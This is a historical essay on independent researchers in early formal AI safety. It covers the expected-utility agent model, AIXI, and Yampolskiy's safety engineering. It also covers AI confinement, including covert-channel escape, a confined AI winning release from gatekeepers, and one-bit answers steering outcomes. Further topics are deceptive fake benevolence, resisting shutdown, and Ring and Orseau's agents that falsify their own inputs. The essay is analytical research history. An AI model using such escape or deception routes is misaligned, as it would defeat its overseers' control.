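# Independent and peripheral contributors to early formal AI safety, 2010–2016

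## The core network, the outsiders and the model of an agent they shared

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their designers did not intend. One branch concerns systems, not yet built, with general intelligence at or above the human level. Between 2010 and 2016 this branch was tiny, and most of its formal writing came from three connected groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU). A few people elsewhere worked on the same problems, among them a biometrics researcher in Kentucky, an emeritus scientist at a space centre in Wisconsin and an associate professor in Paris. Most of them argued about the same idealised agent as the three groups, and their papers make little sense to a reader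 who doesn't know it.

### The core network

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, in 2000. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), it first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers such a system would pose. It also did much outreach, mainly through a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Muehlhauser, its director from 2011, told a Reddit audience that it was "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he announced that it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. That same month, Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the Summit. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January, so earlier papers carry the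 old one.

The research programme was small. The Institute's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano from Berkeley and two Google employees (MIRI, 2013). In March 2014, MIRI announced that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares to work on "Friendly AI theory", its name for the mathematics of machines that would reliably keep benevolent goals (MIRI, 2014).

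FHI was a university institute with a much wider brief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and was constantly short of money. Up to 2016 about 60 per cent of the funding came from Oxford's Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. AI became a main subject almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

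Hutter's group supplied the theory. His 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence described an ideal agent mathematically, but safety was not its subject. The group took up safety later, and was one of the places working on it by the time Everitt, Lea and Hutter surveyed the field in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The other two groups already relied on Hutter's mathematics. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) lists him first among those who had done important work on formalising general intelligence, although the Institute added that nobody had yet connected this work with practical designs.

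"Formal" had a fairly definite meaning in these circles. Work was formal if it defined an agent mathematically and derived the agent's behaviour from the definition. Much careful writing did not meet that standard. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard lists a decade of publications on the ethical design of AI, including his own, and judges much of it "closely reasoned but not mathematical". Burden and colleagues date the shift to formal work to the 2000s, when writers on AI risk took up decision theory and began to treat a machine as a rational agent that maximises expected value. MIRI added mathematical logic, while the outsiders mostly stayed with decision theory. MIRI's researchers worried, for instance, about Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness and so, perhaps, what a machine could prove about the safety of its successor.

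### Who counted as an outsider

Three tests determine whether an author was an outsider. The first is whether the core network paid the author a salary when the work appeared. The second is whether it funded the author in another way, since a university post can depend on an outside grant. The third is whether the author's own institution had an AI safety programme, which would provide colleagues, seminars and a career in the subject even without money from MIRI or FHI. None of the five people in the table drew a salary from the core network when their work appeared, and none worked at an institution known for AI safety.

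| Person | Employer | Usual field | Tie to the core network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | University of Louisville, from 2008 | Behavioural biometrics, digital forensics, pattern recognition | Visiting fellow, and at some point research adviser, of MIRI |
| Bill Hibbard | Space Science and Engineering Center, University of Wisconsin–Madison (emeritus) | Scientific visualisation | A prize from the Singularity Institute in 2012 |
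| Laurent Orseau | AgroParisTech, Paris, from 2007; later DeepMind | Theory of general AI agents | Joint paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore, 2013 |
| Mark Ring | IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute | Reinforcement learning | Indirect, through his co-author Orseau |
| Steve Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems (president) | Computer science | Adviser to MIRI |

Hibbard is the clearest case of an outsider. He had been publishing on the ethics of AI since 2001 and saw himself as an observer of other people's machines. "I'm part of a community studying potential dangers of AI," he told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, and he expected IBM, Google or the American defence research agency DARPA to build the machines. MIRI's *Our Team* page named Omohundro as an adviser in 2024, but this does not establish his relationship with the Institute in 2010.

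Other outsiders included Mark Waser, who proposed that intelligent machines should share human values, and Richard Loosemore, who disputed the argument that a superintelligent machine would ruin us by taking its instructions too literally. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov extended Hutter's agent so that it would adopt the values of the agents around it. Ben Goertzel was an outsider only in the sense that he had left the Singularity Institute, where he had been director of research.

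Yampolskiy's case shows how blurred the line between the core network and the outsiders was. MIRI introduced an interview with him by calling him a past visiting fellow. Anna's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered applicants to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, "but no other stipend". His co-author Joshua Fox had an even looser connection as one of the Institute's research associates. *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* explained that associates were not salaried staff but that the Institute would, for example, cover their travel to conferences where they presented relevant work. A reader asked whether this support was enough to let associates work on the research full time and was told it was not.

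These small sums did not buy anyone's opinions, but they affect how the evidence should be weighed. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Yampolskiy and Fox, calls for machines whose human-friendly values survive repeated self-improvement, which was also the Institute's central concern. The journal *Topoi* published the article in 2013, but the Institute also circulated it under its own heading, with Fox's affiliation to the Institute on the title page. Yampolskiy's agreement with the Institute is therefore not fully independent. The 2011 conference paper that he and Fox expanded into the article lists Yampolskiy as sole author, so it is a better guide to the ideas he brought to the collaboration.

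Orseau's tie to Hutter was different, in that the two shared a problem and a notation. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau describes a paper he was finishing with Hutter and Lattimore. Some years later the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Jan Leike, a doctoral student of Hutter's, and reported that he was working with Orseau, by then at DeepMind, on how learning algorithms react when their reward changes. Hibbard counts three papers at the earlier AGI-11 conference that used the mathematics of rational agents to study how an AI might fail its designers. Orseau and Ring wrote two of them, and Dewey, whom FHI hired the next year, wrote the third.

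### The agent model

In the common model, as Hibbard sets it out, an agent takes an action *a* at each time step *t* and then receives an observation *o* from its environment, each from a finite set. The interaction history, *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), records every action and observation so far. The agent never sees the environment directly and has only this history to work from.

The agent also has a belief, ρ, where ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability it gives to observation *o* if the history is *h* and it now does *a*. Its utility function, *u*, gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1. Its discount, γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. With γ at 0.9, utility ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same utility now.

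Two equations then fix how good any situation is:

v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The maximum in the first equation runs over all actions *a*, and the sum in the second over all observations *o*. The first gives the value of a history as its own utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second gives the value of an action as the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories it may lead to. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation alternates between best actions and possible observations without end. The total stays finite because utility never exceeds 1 and the discount shrinks every later term. With γ at 0.9, no history can have a value above 10.

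Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the present history has utility 0.5. A cautious action is certain to lead to a history worth 2. A bold action leads to a history worth 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to one worth 0, so its value is 3. The agent's whole policy is to take the action with the highest value, so it chooses the bold one, and the present history is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

An agent of this kind therefore has no motives outside *u*, such as an instinct for self-preservation. If it resists being switched off, it does so because the histories in which it keeps running score higher. For this reason Hibbard objects to the terms "drives" and "instrumental goals" for such machines and prefers "unintended instrumental actions". The distinction matters because it moves the whole safety question into the choice of *u* and ρ, since a designer who gets both right has no other motives to suppress.

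A real AI may not resemble this agent. Hibbard defends the model with a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s: any set of preferences that satisfies a few basic axioms can be written as a utility function. An agent that follows some other scheme must then either break the axioms or do worse by its own standards. Burden and colleagues reply that human beings, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. They leave open whether the same holds for machines. I think both sides have a point, but only if the theorem is kept to what it covers. It shows how coherent preferences can be represented, not whether training or engineering will produce them. The results in the outsiders' papers likewise depend on the agent having coherent preferences.

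### AIXI

The model does not specify the agent's beliefs or utility. Hutter's AIXI, which he also called universal AI, specifies both. It uses reward as utility. Each observation consists of an ordinary percept and a number, the reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. This makes AIXI a reinforcement-learning agent, one that tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

AIXI forms its beliefs by considering every computer program that could be producing its observations. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world turns the agent's actions into what the agent sees. In keeping with Ockham's razor, AIXI gives shorter programs more weight at the start. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 30-bit program with about one in a billion. As the history grows, AIXI discards each program that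 would have produced anything different from what it has seen. It uses the remaining programs, still weighted by length, to predict what will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Hutter proved that this agent maximises expected value and that no computer can run it. There are infinitely many programs to try, some never finish, and no general procedure can tell which. Researchers therefore either prove results about AIXI as a limiting case or approximate it. Hibbard's replacement is a single finite program, the most probable one given the history, which a computer could in principle find by exhaustive search.

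Orseau doubted that anyone could tackle general AI seriously without understanding AIXI, which in his view unites learning, planning, curiosity and prediction in one short definition. Authors who wrote no equations also drew on it. Yampolskiy and Fox, for example, point out that AIXI is maximally intelligent whatever reward one gives it, and infer that great intelligence need not come with any concern for human welfare.

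Orseau was just as clear that the model puts the agent's mind outside the world. The agent sends out actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can alter the process that chooses those actions. A real program would run on a computer inside the environment, where others could read, damage or rewrite it. Orseau grants that the standard model can handle some physical danger, since an agent can foresee that a falling anvil will crush its body and end its rewards. The model fails when the anvil can reach the agent's brain or a hacker can reach its memory. He and Ring therefore started instead with a block of memory in a realistic world and asked which initial setting of its bits would lead to the best expected future. They also found that when the environment can edit an agent's record of its own history, a fixed, deterministic policy is not always the best one, whereas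 AIXI is both deterministic and optimal in the standard model, where such edits are impossible.

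## Yampolskiy's case for safety engineering and confinement

Roman Yampolskiy's main contribution was to argue that AI safety is an engineering problem. Most of the other outsiders asked which utility function an ideal agent should have, but Yampolskiy, who had worked on biometrics and digital forensics, treated the machine as a product and asked what its makers would have to show before anyone could trust it. He presented this view in 2011 at a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. His paper appeared in the proceedings two years later as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2013).

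### Against machine ethics

Machine ethics tries to build machines that can make moral judgements. By 2011 there were related fields such as roboethics, cyborg ethics and artificial morality, and Yampolskiy thought that the number of fields gave a false impression of progress. Most of the papers did little more than argue over which moral code to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. He wanted practising computer scientists to take over the work, using algorithms and experiments.

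Yampolskiy thought the search for a correct ethical code hopeless because ethical norms are not universal, so no code the designers chose would satisfy all of humanity. A similar objection applies to his own call for machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", since laws also differ between countries and somebody has to decide what counts as safe. His position is easier to defend as a point about degree. People who will never agree on an ethical theory do agree that a lift should not fall, so an engineer can specify a safe lift without settling the theory. This becomes harder as machines become more general. A machine that allots hospital beds needs a specification that ranks some patients above others, and people disagree about that ranking for the same reasons that they disagree about ethics.

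Yampolskiy cited in support the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued in 2009 that people and robots need shared laws more than shared values. While robots are roughly as capable as people, the two sides can trade, and the law settles their disputes. Once robots are far more capable, people are like retirees choosing a country to live in, who have little to sell and mostly want their property respected. On this view, what robots want hardly matters as long as they obey laws that also protect people.

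Yampolskiy also objected to the moral Turing test, a standard proposed by machine ethicists that a machine would pass if its moral performance matched a human's. Humans sometimes do wrong, so a machine that matched them would too, and nobody should accept that in a product. This is a sound objection to imitating humans but a weak one to machine ethics in general, because machine ethicists can aim higher than ordinary human conduct. Yampolskiy cites Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser for the test, and they are also his source for this objection.

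Yampolskiy concluded that nobody needs what the philosopher James Moor called a full ethical agent, a machine that works out right and wrong for itself. In his later interview with MIRI, he described the alternative, AI safety engineering, as an approach that treats an AI system as a product, in which the designer's only worry is product liability and the test is whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. He also argued on political grounds that once people hand moral authority to machines they cannot take it back, and that since nobody can reward or punish a machine for its decisions, the result would be "an immortal dictator". He used military drones as an example. A fully autonomous drone has to decide which people are enemies worth killing, while a drone with a human in the loop may find possible targets by itself but leaves a person to decide whether to fire. He acknowledged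 that real cases are less clear-cut.

Yampolskiy's own paper contains a reason to doubt that such an arrangement would last. It quotes at length from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who expected people to accept more and more machine decisions because these worked out better than human ones, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He thought this would happen without machines seizing power or people deliberately surrendering it. If that is right, the officer who approves the drone's targets will come to approve whatever it proposes. Though nominally still a tool, the drone would be making the judgements that Yampolskiy wanted to keep from it.

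### A proof that survives redesign

Yampolskiy's grand challenge for the new field was to develop safety mechanisms for systems that improve themselves. If a machine can design the next generation of machines as well as a human engineer can, its successor can design another, and so on without human help. The safety mechanism that engineers built into the original must still work after thousands of generations. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check.

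He asked for proof where engineers usually accept good odds because a small risk at each redesign becomes a large one over many redesigns. If a safeguard has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, independently of the others, its chance of surviving a thousand is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving three thousand is about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the risk per redesign stays constant. If the first redesign carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however many redesigns followed. The challenge therefore requires either certainty at every step or machines that become better at checking their successors faster than the successors become harder to check.

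The demand that outsiders be able to check the proof is also sensible, because checking a proof is mechanical and can be far easier than finding one. A simple, well-understood program could in principle check a proof that only a much more capable machine could have produced. But checking a proof that a machine obeys its specification does not show whether the specification is good.

Yampolskiy reported several objections and did not answer them. Some researchers thought the problem was insoluble, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. Errors multiply, perhaps exponentially, as a system becomes more complex, and a self-improving system would be the hardest of all to debug. One bug would void every guarantee. A hardware fault or short circuit could also introduce the bug after the design was complete, so even a flawless proof about the design would not prevent it.

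Formal work on a smaller version of the problem had begun thirteen years earlier. Yampolskiy credits three papers by Diana Gordon, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory who later published as Gordon-Spears and as Spears. The first, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*, is from the 1998 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the bibliography ML Anthology. Her method is clearest in a 2000 paper that he does not list, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*.

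Gordon wanted agents that adapt while they work and remain predictable. Each agent follows a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. A verifier first proves that the plan satisfies constraints on behaviour. As it works, the agent changes its plan through random alterations of the kind used in evolutionary algorithms. After each change, the verifier checks the plan again, and the system repairs it if it breaks a constraint. But full verification is slow, and the agent has to respond quickly.

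To avoid unnecessary checking, she proved that certain kinds of alteration always preserve certain useful classes of constraint, so the agent can make them without a new check. For alterations without such a guarantee, she devised faster methods that build on the earlier verification. As an illustration (not hers), suppose the constraint is that the agent never enters a forbidden state. Deleting a transition from the plan cannot open a new route to that state, so no new check is needed, but adding a transition can, so the plan must be checked again. The guarantee also depends on the constraint, since deleting a transition may violate a requirement that the agent always return to base.

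The grand challenge amounts to Gordon's loop of adapting, checking and repairing, applied to a machine that can change everything about itself. Her version was tractable because the plan was finite, she knew in advance every kind of change the agent could make, and the constraints were precise statements about the plan. None of these conditions holds for a generally intelligent machine that redesigns its own learning process. Gordon's work shows that formal assurance and learning can coexist, but it gives little reason to expect the same in the case that worried Yampolskiy.

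### Review boards and the case against AGI research

Yampolskiy also argued that research into artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unethical, though he did not object to programs that sort mail or check spelling. He reasoned that a true AGI could solve problems of any kind and improve itself, so it could outcompete people in every domain and make humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction". It might also be conscious as people are, in which case experiments on it could cause suffering.

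The claim that people would go extinct because machines no longer needed them requires a further premise. People do not need elephants and could easily wipe them out, yet they spend money on preserving them. Yampolskiy records this example of arguing from human behaviour to machine behaviour in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), his survey of proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines. Yampolskiy and Fox later supplied the missing premise, arguing that a machine indifferent to people would compete with them for resources and use up matter and energy they need to stay alive.

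The argument from suffering conflicts with Yampolskiy's claim, a page later, that robots should not have rights because machines cannot feel pain. If they cannot, experiments on them cannot be cruel, and half of his case against AGI research fails. He also offers a weaker version of the claim, that engineers could design machines to feel nothing. This is consistent with the argument from suffering, but it makes machine suffering a reason to design carefully, when he had used it as a reason not to do the research at all.

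Yampolskiy proposed review boards like those that vet medical experiments. A panel of AI experts would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited system or might lead to full AGI. Research that might lead to full AGI would lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for work on safety measures. Yampolskiy and Fox added two precedents. Institutional review boards have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s and have changed practice despite limited powers of enforcement. The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 drew up rules for work with recombinant DNA, and their colleagues have largely followed them even though cheating offered an advantage.

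The precedents support the idea that scientists can restrain themselves, but they are less helpful for judging whether a board could recognise the research in question. A medical board considers the possible effects of a known procedure on a known group of people. An AI board would have to forecast which line of work will lead to general intelligence, when no one has built such a system and experts disagree about how to do it. A board that controls grants also cannot restrain people who do not need them. Yampolskiy came to accept this, telling MIRI that falling hardware costs were making it possible for single inventors and small teams to build AI, that the first AI might come "out of a garage somewhere", and that not much could be done to prevent it.

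### The version written with Fox

When Yampolskiy and Fox expanded the conference paper for the journal *Topoi*, they kept much of its structure and many of its sentences but reversed its central recommendation. The 2011 paper recommended building machines that stay within the law and their specification. In the joint article, they condemn attempts to make AI safe by constraining its behaviour, and call for machines that have human-friendly values and provably keep them.

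They argue that a machine more intelligent than its makers can get around any rule its makers write. They therefore add a condition to the grand challenge. The AI "must want to cooperate" from the beginning, so the safety mechanism can't be a rule or a constraint. They also reject Hanson's argument, which Yampolskiy had called elegant. In their view, law keeps the peace among people because each person fears punishment and gains from trade, but a machine more powerful than the state that enforces the law has neither motive.

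They then considered whether a machine might show its good intentions. An engineered AI could display its source code for inspection, which no human can do, and a more intelligent one might even prove its benevolence. If weak early machines had an incentive to become verifiably benevolent, they might remain so once they were strong enough to break their promises with impunity. But they also noted that a machine that can fake benevolence does better than one that has it, so if the ability to deceive grows faster than the ability to signal honestly, the signals will do more harm than good.

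The joint article keeps the 2011 paper's premise that no ethical code is universal. Yampolskiy had concluded from it that ethics should be left out of the machine. He and Fox instead reject any single principle, person or culture as the source of the machine's values and propose building in the whole ensemble of human values at once. How to do that remains open. They also concede that the decision theories of their time could not handle a system whose decisions concern its own future decisions, so nobody could yet prove formally that a machine would preserve its goals.

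In his solo paper, Yampolskiy said that a machine should never make a non-trivial moral judgement about people. In the later paper with Fox, he allowed such judgements if we are confident, "preferably with mathematical certainty", that they match what we truly consider ethical. He had also first called AGI research unethical in itself, but with Fox he objected to doing it without careful safety design in advance.

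The change probably does not represent Yampolskiy's own considered view. In the MIRI interview he returned to his 2011 position and stated it more strongly, saying of the road to friendly AI that "all steps on that path are simply impossible". He argued that nobody can program human values into a machine because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if they were fixed and consistent, we could not know that an intelligence greater than ours would continue to enforce them as it learned and rewrote itself. He also expected such a machine to discard its friendliness as a bias. He was therefore denying that anyone can do what the joint article challenges scientists to do. The most likely explanation is that this part of the article came from Fox and the Singularity Institute's literature.

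### Muehlhauser's objection

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, conducted the interview. He regarded machine ethics and safety engineering as complementary. He thought engineering constraints might be enough for the limited systems of the time, but would fail once machines were fully autonomous and generally intelligent, so those machines would need to share human goals. He asked whether Yampolskiy thought that safety engineering could cope with such machines, or that the world could agree never to build them.

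Yampolskiy accepted the objection. Safety engineering works only on systems that are not fully autonomous. He thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe and so should not exist, but he did not expect to persuade the world of this, and on reflection he did not want the measures needed to enforce a ban. Societies such as the Amish or North Korea are unlikely to build a superintelligence soon, but forcing everyone else to live at a similar level of technology would be neither practical nor desirable.

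Muehlhauser pointed out that this left no winning option, and Yampolskiy agreed that there was no permanent and completely safe solution. Confinement and safety engineering were temporary measures that would at best "delay the full outbreak of problems". Beyond that, he thought people could only hope to be lucky. AGI might prove impossible or happen to be neutral towards people, or a war over the technology might prevent its development. His most hopeful possibility was that more safety research would make the danger plain and reduce the effort to build AGI, as had happened, at least for a time, with biological and chemical weapons and human cloning.

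With this concession, Yampolskiy gave up on the grand challenge of his 2011 paper, which required proof. By the time of the interview, he believed that the best available result was a probabilistic proof that a system respects some fixed constraints. A probabilistic safeguard with a constant risk per generation eventually fails, so he was consistent in expecting only delay.

Muehlhauser did not claim that certainty was possible either. MIRI (2014) later wrote that formal proofs about an AGI serve only as especially strong probabilistic evidence, because the assumptions behind them may be wrong. For Muehlhauser, the question was whether the risk could be made small enough to be worth taking, especially if other people were about to switch on less careful systems. Yampolskiy argued that the risk can't be zero and treated this as a reason not to build the machine. That follows only if any remaining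 risk is unacceptable or if the remaining risk is large. The first standard would rule out most technology, although the stakes here are much higher. Yampolskiy gave no estimate to support the second.

Yampolskiy has since continued to hold AI safety to a strict standard. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), he writes that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety must make sure that none succeeds. The abstract also calls that level of performance unachievable.

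### Who coined "AI safety"

Yampolskiy often receives credit for naming the field. The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) with him credits him with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation (2025), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, repeated the claim when it gave him its annual Guardian Award and named the Thessaloniki paper as the source.

The paper itself is evidence against the claim. Yampolskiy introduces one expression as new, "AI Safety Engineering", with the words "we will term". In the same paragraph he describes a common theme "in AI safety research", as if his readers already knew what that was. Near the end he reports that AI safety has begun to appear in mainstream publications, perhaps thanks to advocates such as the Singularity Institute.

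Yampolskiy did not coin the phrase "AI safety". Bill Hibbard used it in May 2003 in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message he sent to two mailing lists during a dispute about the Singularity Institute's guidelines for friendly AI. He argued that the proper domain for "ensuring AI safety" was the machine's values, not its reflective thought processes. He did not explain the phrase, which suggests that it was already natural among people on those lists. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed staff of the Institute. In a marginal comment on the published notes, Karnofsky (2011), a staff member says he assumes "AI safety outreach" is also a significant goal. Neither source is an academic publication, so Yampolskiy may still have been among the first to use the phrase in a scholarly volume.

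The term "AI safety" came into wide use later still, around 2015 according to *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. The essayist thinks the term was adopted to make work on human extinction respectable by grouping it with ordinary concerns such as self-driving car crashes. Yampolskiy's product analogy would have suited that broader meaning well, but the essay attributes the change to a strategy within the field and does not trace it to him.

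Yampolskiy has a better claim to the longer phrase, "AI safety engineering," which MIRI adopted. In its August 2014 post, MIRI warned that "AI safety engineering will become much more difficult" if AI methods continued to become more powerful and harder for people to inspect. It listed extensions of Gordon's incremental reverification among useful projects, and cited Yampolskiy's work on confinement for the risk that an agent will look for loopholes in its restrictions. But MIRI conceived of the work differently. It distinguished research on whether a system meets its specification from research on what the specification should be, and put most of its own effort into the latter, while Yampolskiy's product model largely takes the specification for granted.

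### Confinement

Confinement is the temporary measure that Yampolskiy developed furthest. The idea of keeping a dangerous intelligence in sealed hardware was common in discussions of superintelligence. He traced it to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines more capable than humans and study their output safely. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea into a "leakproof" version of the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Chalmers proposed that the first such machines should exist only in simulated worlds until people fully understood how they tend to behave.

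Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof system, from which no information reaches us, would be "impossible, or at least pointless", since we could not even observe it. A system that tells us something useful affects us, so its confinement is incomplete. He still thought it safer to build the first AIs in simulation than to give them physical bodies.

Yampolskiy took the problem from Chalmers and restated it in computer security terms. His article *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) defines the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without the confinement authority's authorisation. Any unauthorised exchange counts as an escape. Legitimate channels are those the designers provided for communication, such as a screen, and covert channels are any other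 features of the system that can carry a message.

The definition improves on loose talk of boxes by focusing on the control of information, where earlier writers had thought mainly about physical barriers and connections. It also escapes Chalmers's dilemma by permitting some communication and distinguishing what is authorised from what is not. Borrowing from computer security was apt as well. In a 2014 post, MIRI noted that researchers had successfully studied covert channels decades before anyone saw one in the wild, and cited this as evidence that early work on a hypothetical danger can be useful.

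Yampolskiy's definition does not cover the content of authorised messages. If the AI gives bad advice through the proper channel and its keepers follow it, harm results even though nothing has escaped by his definition. Confinement in this sense is one component of safety, and its value depends on how well the authority judges what it lets through.

Many writers doubted that confinement could hold, and Yampolskiy's survey describes this as the general consensus. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that one of their days gives him more than 2,700 years to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five games against a human gatekeeper and won his release in three. Five games between people are weak evidence, but they count against the assumption that a gatekeeper is safe simply because he knows he must refuse.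 In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues added a theoretical limit in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They showed that a program that could decide for every possible program whether running it would harm people could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Yampolskiy described his protocol as a more secure environment that "might delay" harm while people benefit from the machine. He did not claim to have refuted the doubters. Yampolskiy and Fox called all such strategies stopgaps that may prove useful until superhuman intelligence arrives, and thought they might reduce the danger while a system is still improving towards that level.

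### Safe questions

The protocol limits what the keepers may ask, and Yampolskiy explained this part in the most detail. Nick Bostrom had already proposed an "oracle" AI that only answers questions, and Yampolskiy noted that oracles could range from a machine that answers anything to one that replies yes, no or unknown within a single subject. In 2011 he defined a safe question as one that a human could answer without the superintelligence's help.

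Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, which he thinks are equally likely to work. Each would take about three years to develop and test. Starting with the wrong one would only delay the cure by three years, so he asks the AI which to try first. Yampolskiy gives several reasons why this is safe. The two answers are equally probable. The scientist could find the answer unaided, so the AI's help is like a lucky guess in a multiple-choice test and will "in no way change the outcome". The answer also fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide another message in it.

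The claim about the outcome is false, because the date of a cure is part of the outcome. If exactly one of the cures works, as the example implies, a scientist who tosses a coin needs three years if he is lucky and six if he is not, or four and a half on average. A truthful AI reduces this to three years and a lying AI raises it to six, a difference of a year and a half from the coin's average either way. For a disease that kills millions of people every year, this gives a one-bit answer a great deal of power.

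The AI's influence grows if more than one cure can work, which the phrase "an equal chance of working" allows. If each cure independently works with probability one half, both work in a quarter of cases. The scientist will probably stop at the first success, so when both work, the AI's answer determines which treatment the world uses. The two might differ in price or in side effects that appear only decades later. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that the answer cannot be a trick because a human developed the solution. A human did devise both options, but the AI chose between them, possibly for reasons the scientist doesn't know.

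Yampolskiy's comparison with luck has the same flaw. Unlike a lucky guess, the AI's answer depends on what the AI is trying to achieve, and if its aims are bad, the answer may be systematically worse than a guess.

The method is still useful because a coin toss could have produced any answer the AI can give. The worst result of a single question is therefore no worse than what the scientist would have risked without the machine, provided he was really ready to try both options and reads nothing more into the reply. This limits the possible damage, unlike an open-ended conversation with a superintelligence. It also limits the benefit. The AI can save the scientist time on his own ideas, but it cannot give him a third cure he never thought of, and people would presumably want a superintelligence for its better ideas.

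Yampolskiy and Fox tightened the definition by requiring that the question come with predefined options and that a person be able to verify the answer without the AI's help. This is an improvement because verification can expose a lie. If the AI recommends the first cure and it fails while the second succeeds, the scientist learns something about the AI, but only after six years. Even then, he can't tell from one wrong answer whether the AI lied or made a mistake.

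In both versions, a panel of trained AI safety engineers reviews each question before anyone asks it. The reviewers would know the design of the AI and its environment and keep up with machine ethics, though Yampolskiy had called that field's approach wrong. He thought they might also need training in computer psychology, a profession that did not yet exist, and in artimetrics, a speciality of his that involves identifying and authenticating software agents and avatars. Yampolskiy and Fox admit that review is not guaranteed to work against a machine that can outwit the reviewers, and they expect it to help mainly with systems below human level.

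Reviewing questions one at a time would also miss their cumulative effect. After twenty questions with two answers each, the AI has picked one path out of more than a million. Coin tosses would produce that path with a probability of less than one in a million, so it is little reassurance that luck could have led to the same result. A panel would have to limit the number of questions and consider where a whole series of answers might lead, which is much harder than judging whether both answers to a single question are harmless.

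## Ring and Orseau's agents that falsify their own inputs

Yampolskiy wanted engineers to show that a machine meets its specification, but Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents that meet theirs perfectly and still do nothing their designers wanted. In the standard model, an agent learns about the world only through its observations, and the simplest way to give it a purpose is to define its utility over them. An agent that can choose what it observes can then get the highest possible utility regardless of what happens in the outside world.

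Ring and Orseau developed the idea in two papers for AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an agent that can rewrite its own program, in an environment that can read the program but not change it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) also gives the agent control over its inputs, and then lets the environment rewrite the agent.

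### Four agents

Both papers compare the same four agents, which all follow the standard model and differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight utility at different times. Ring and Orseau set the weight of each future step with a horizon function, whereas Hibbard's version of the model uses a discount γ.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
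| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation; otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), the negative of the history's prior probability | A single step, a fixed distance ahead |

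AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with one particular belief, the one that favours short programs.

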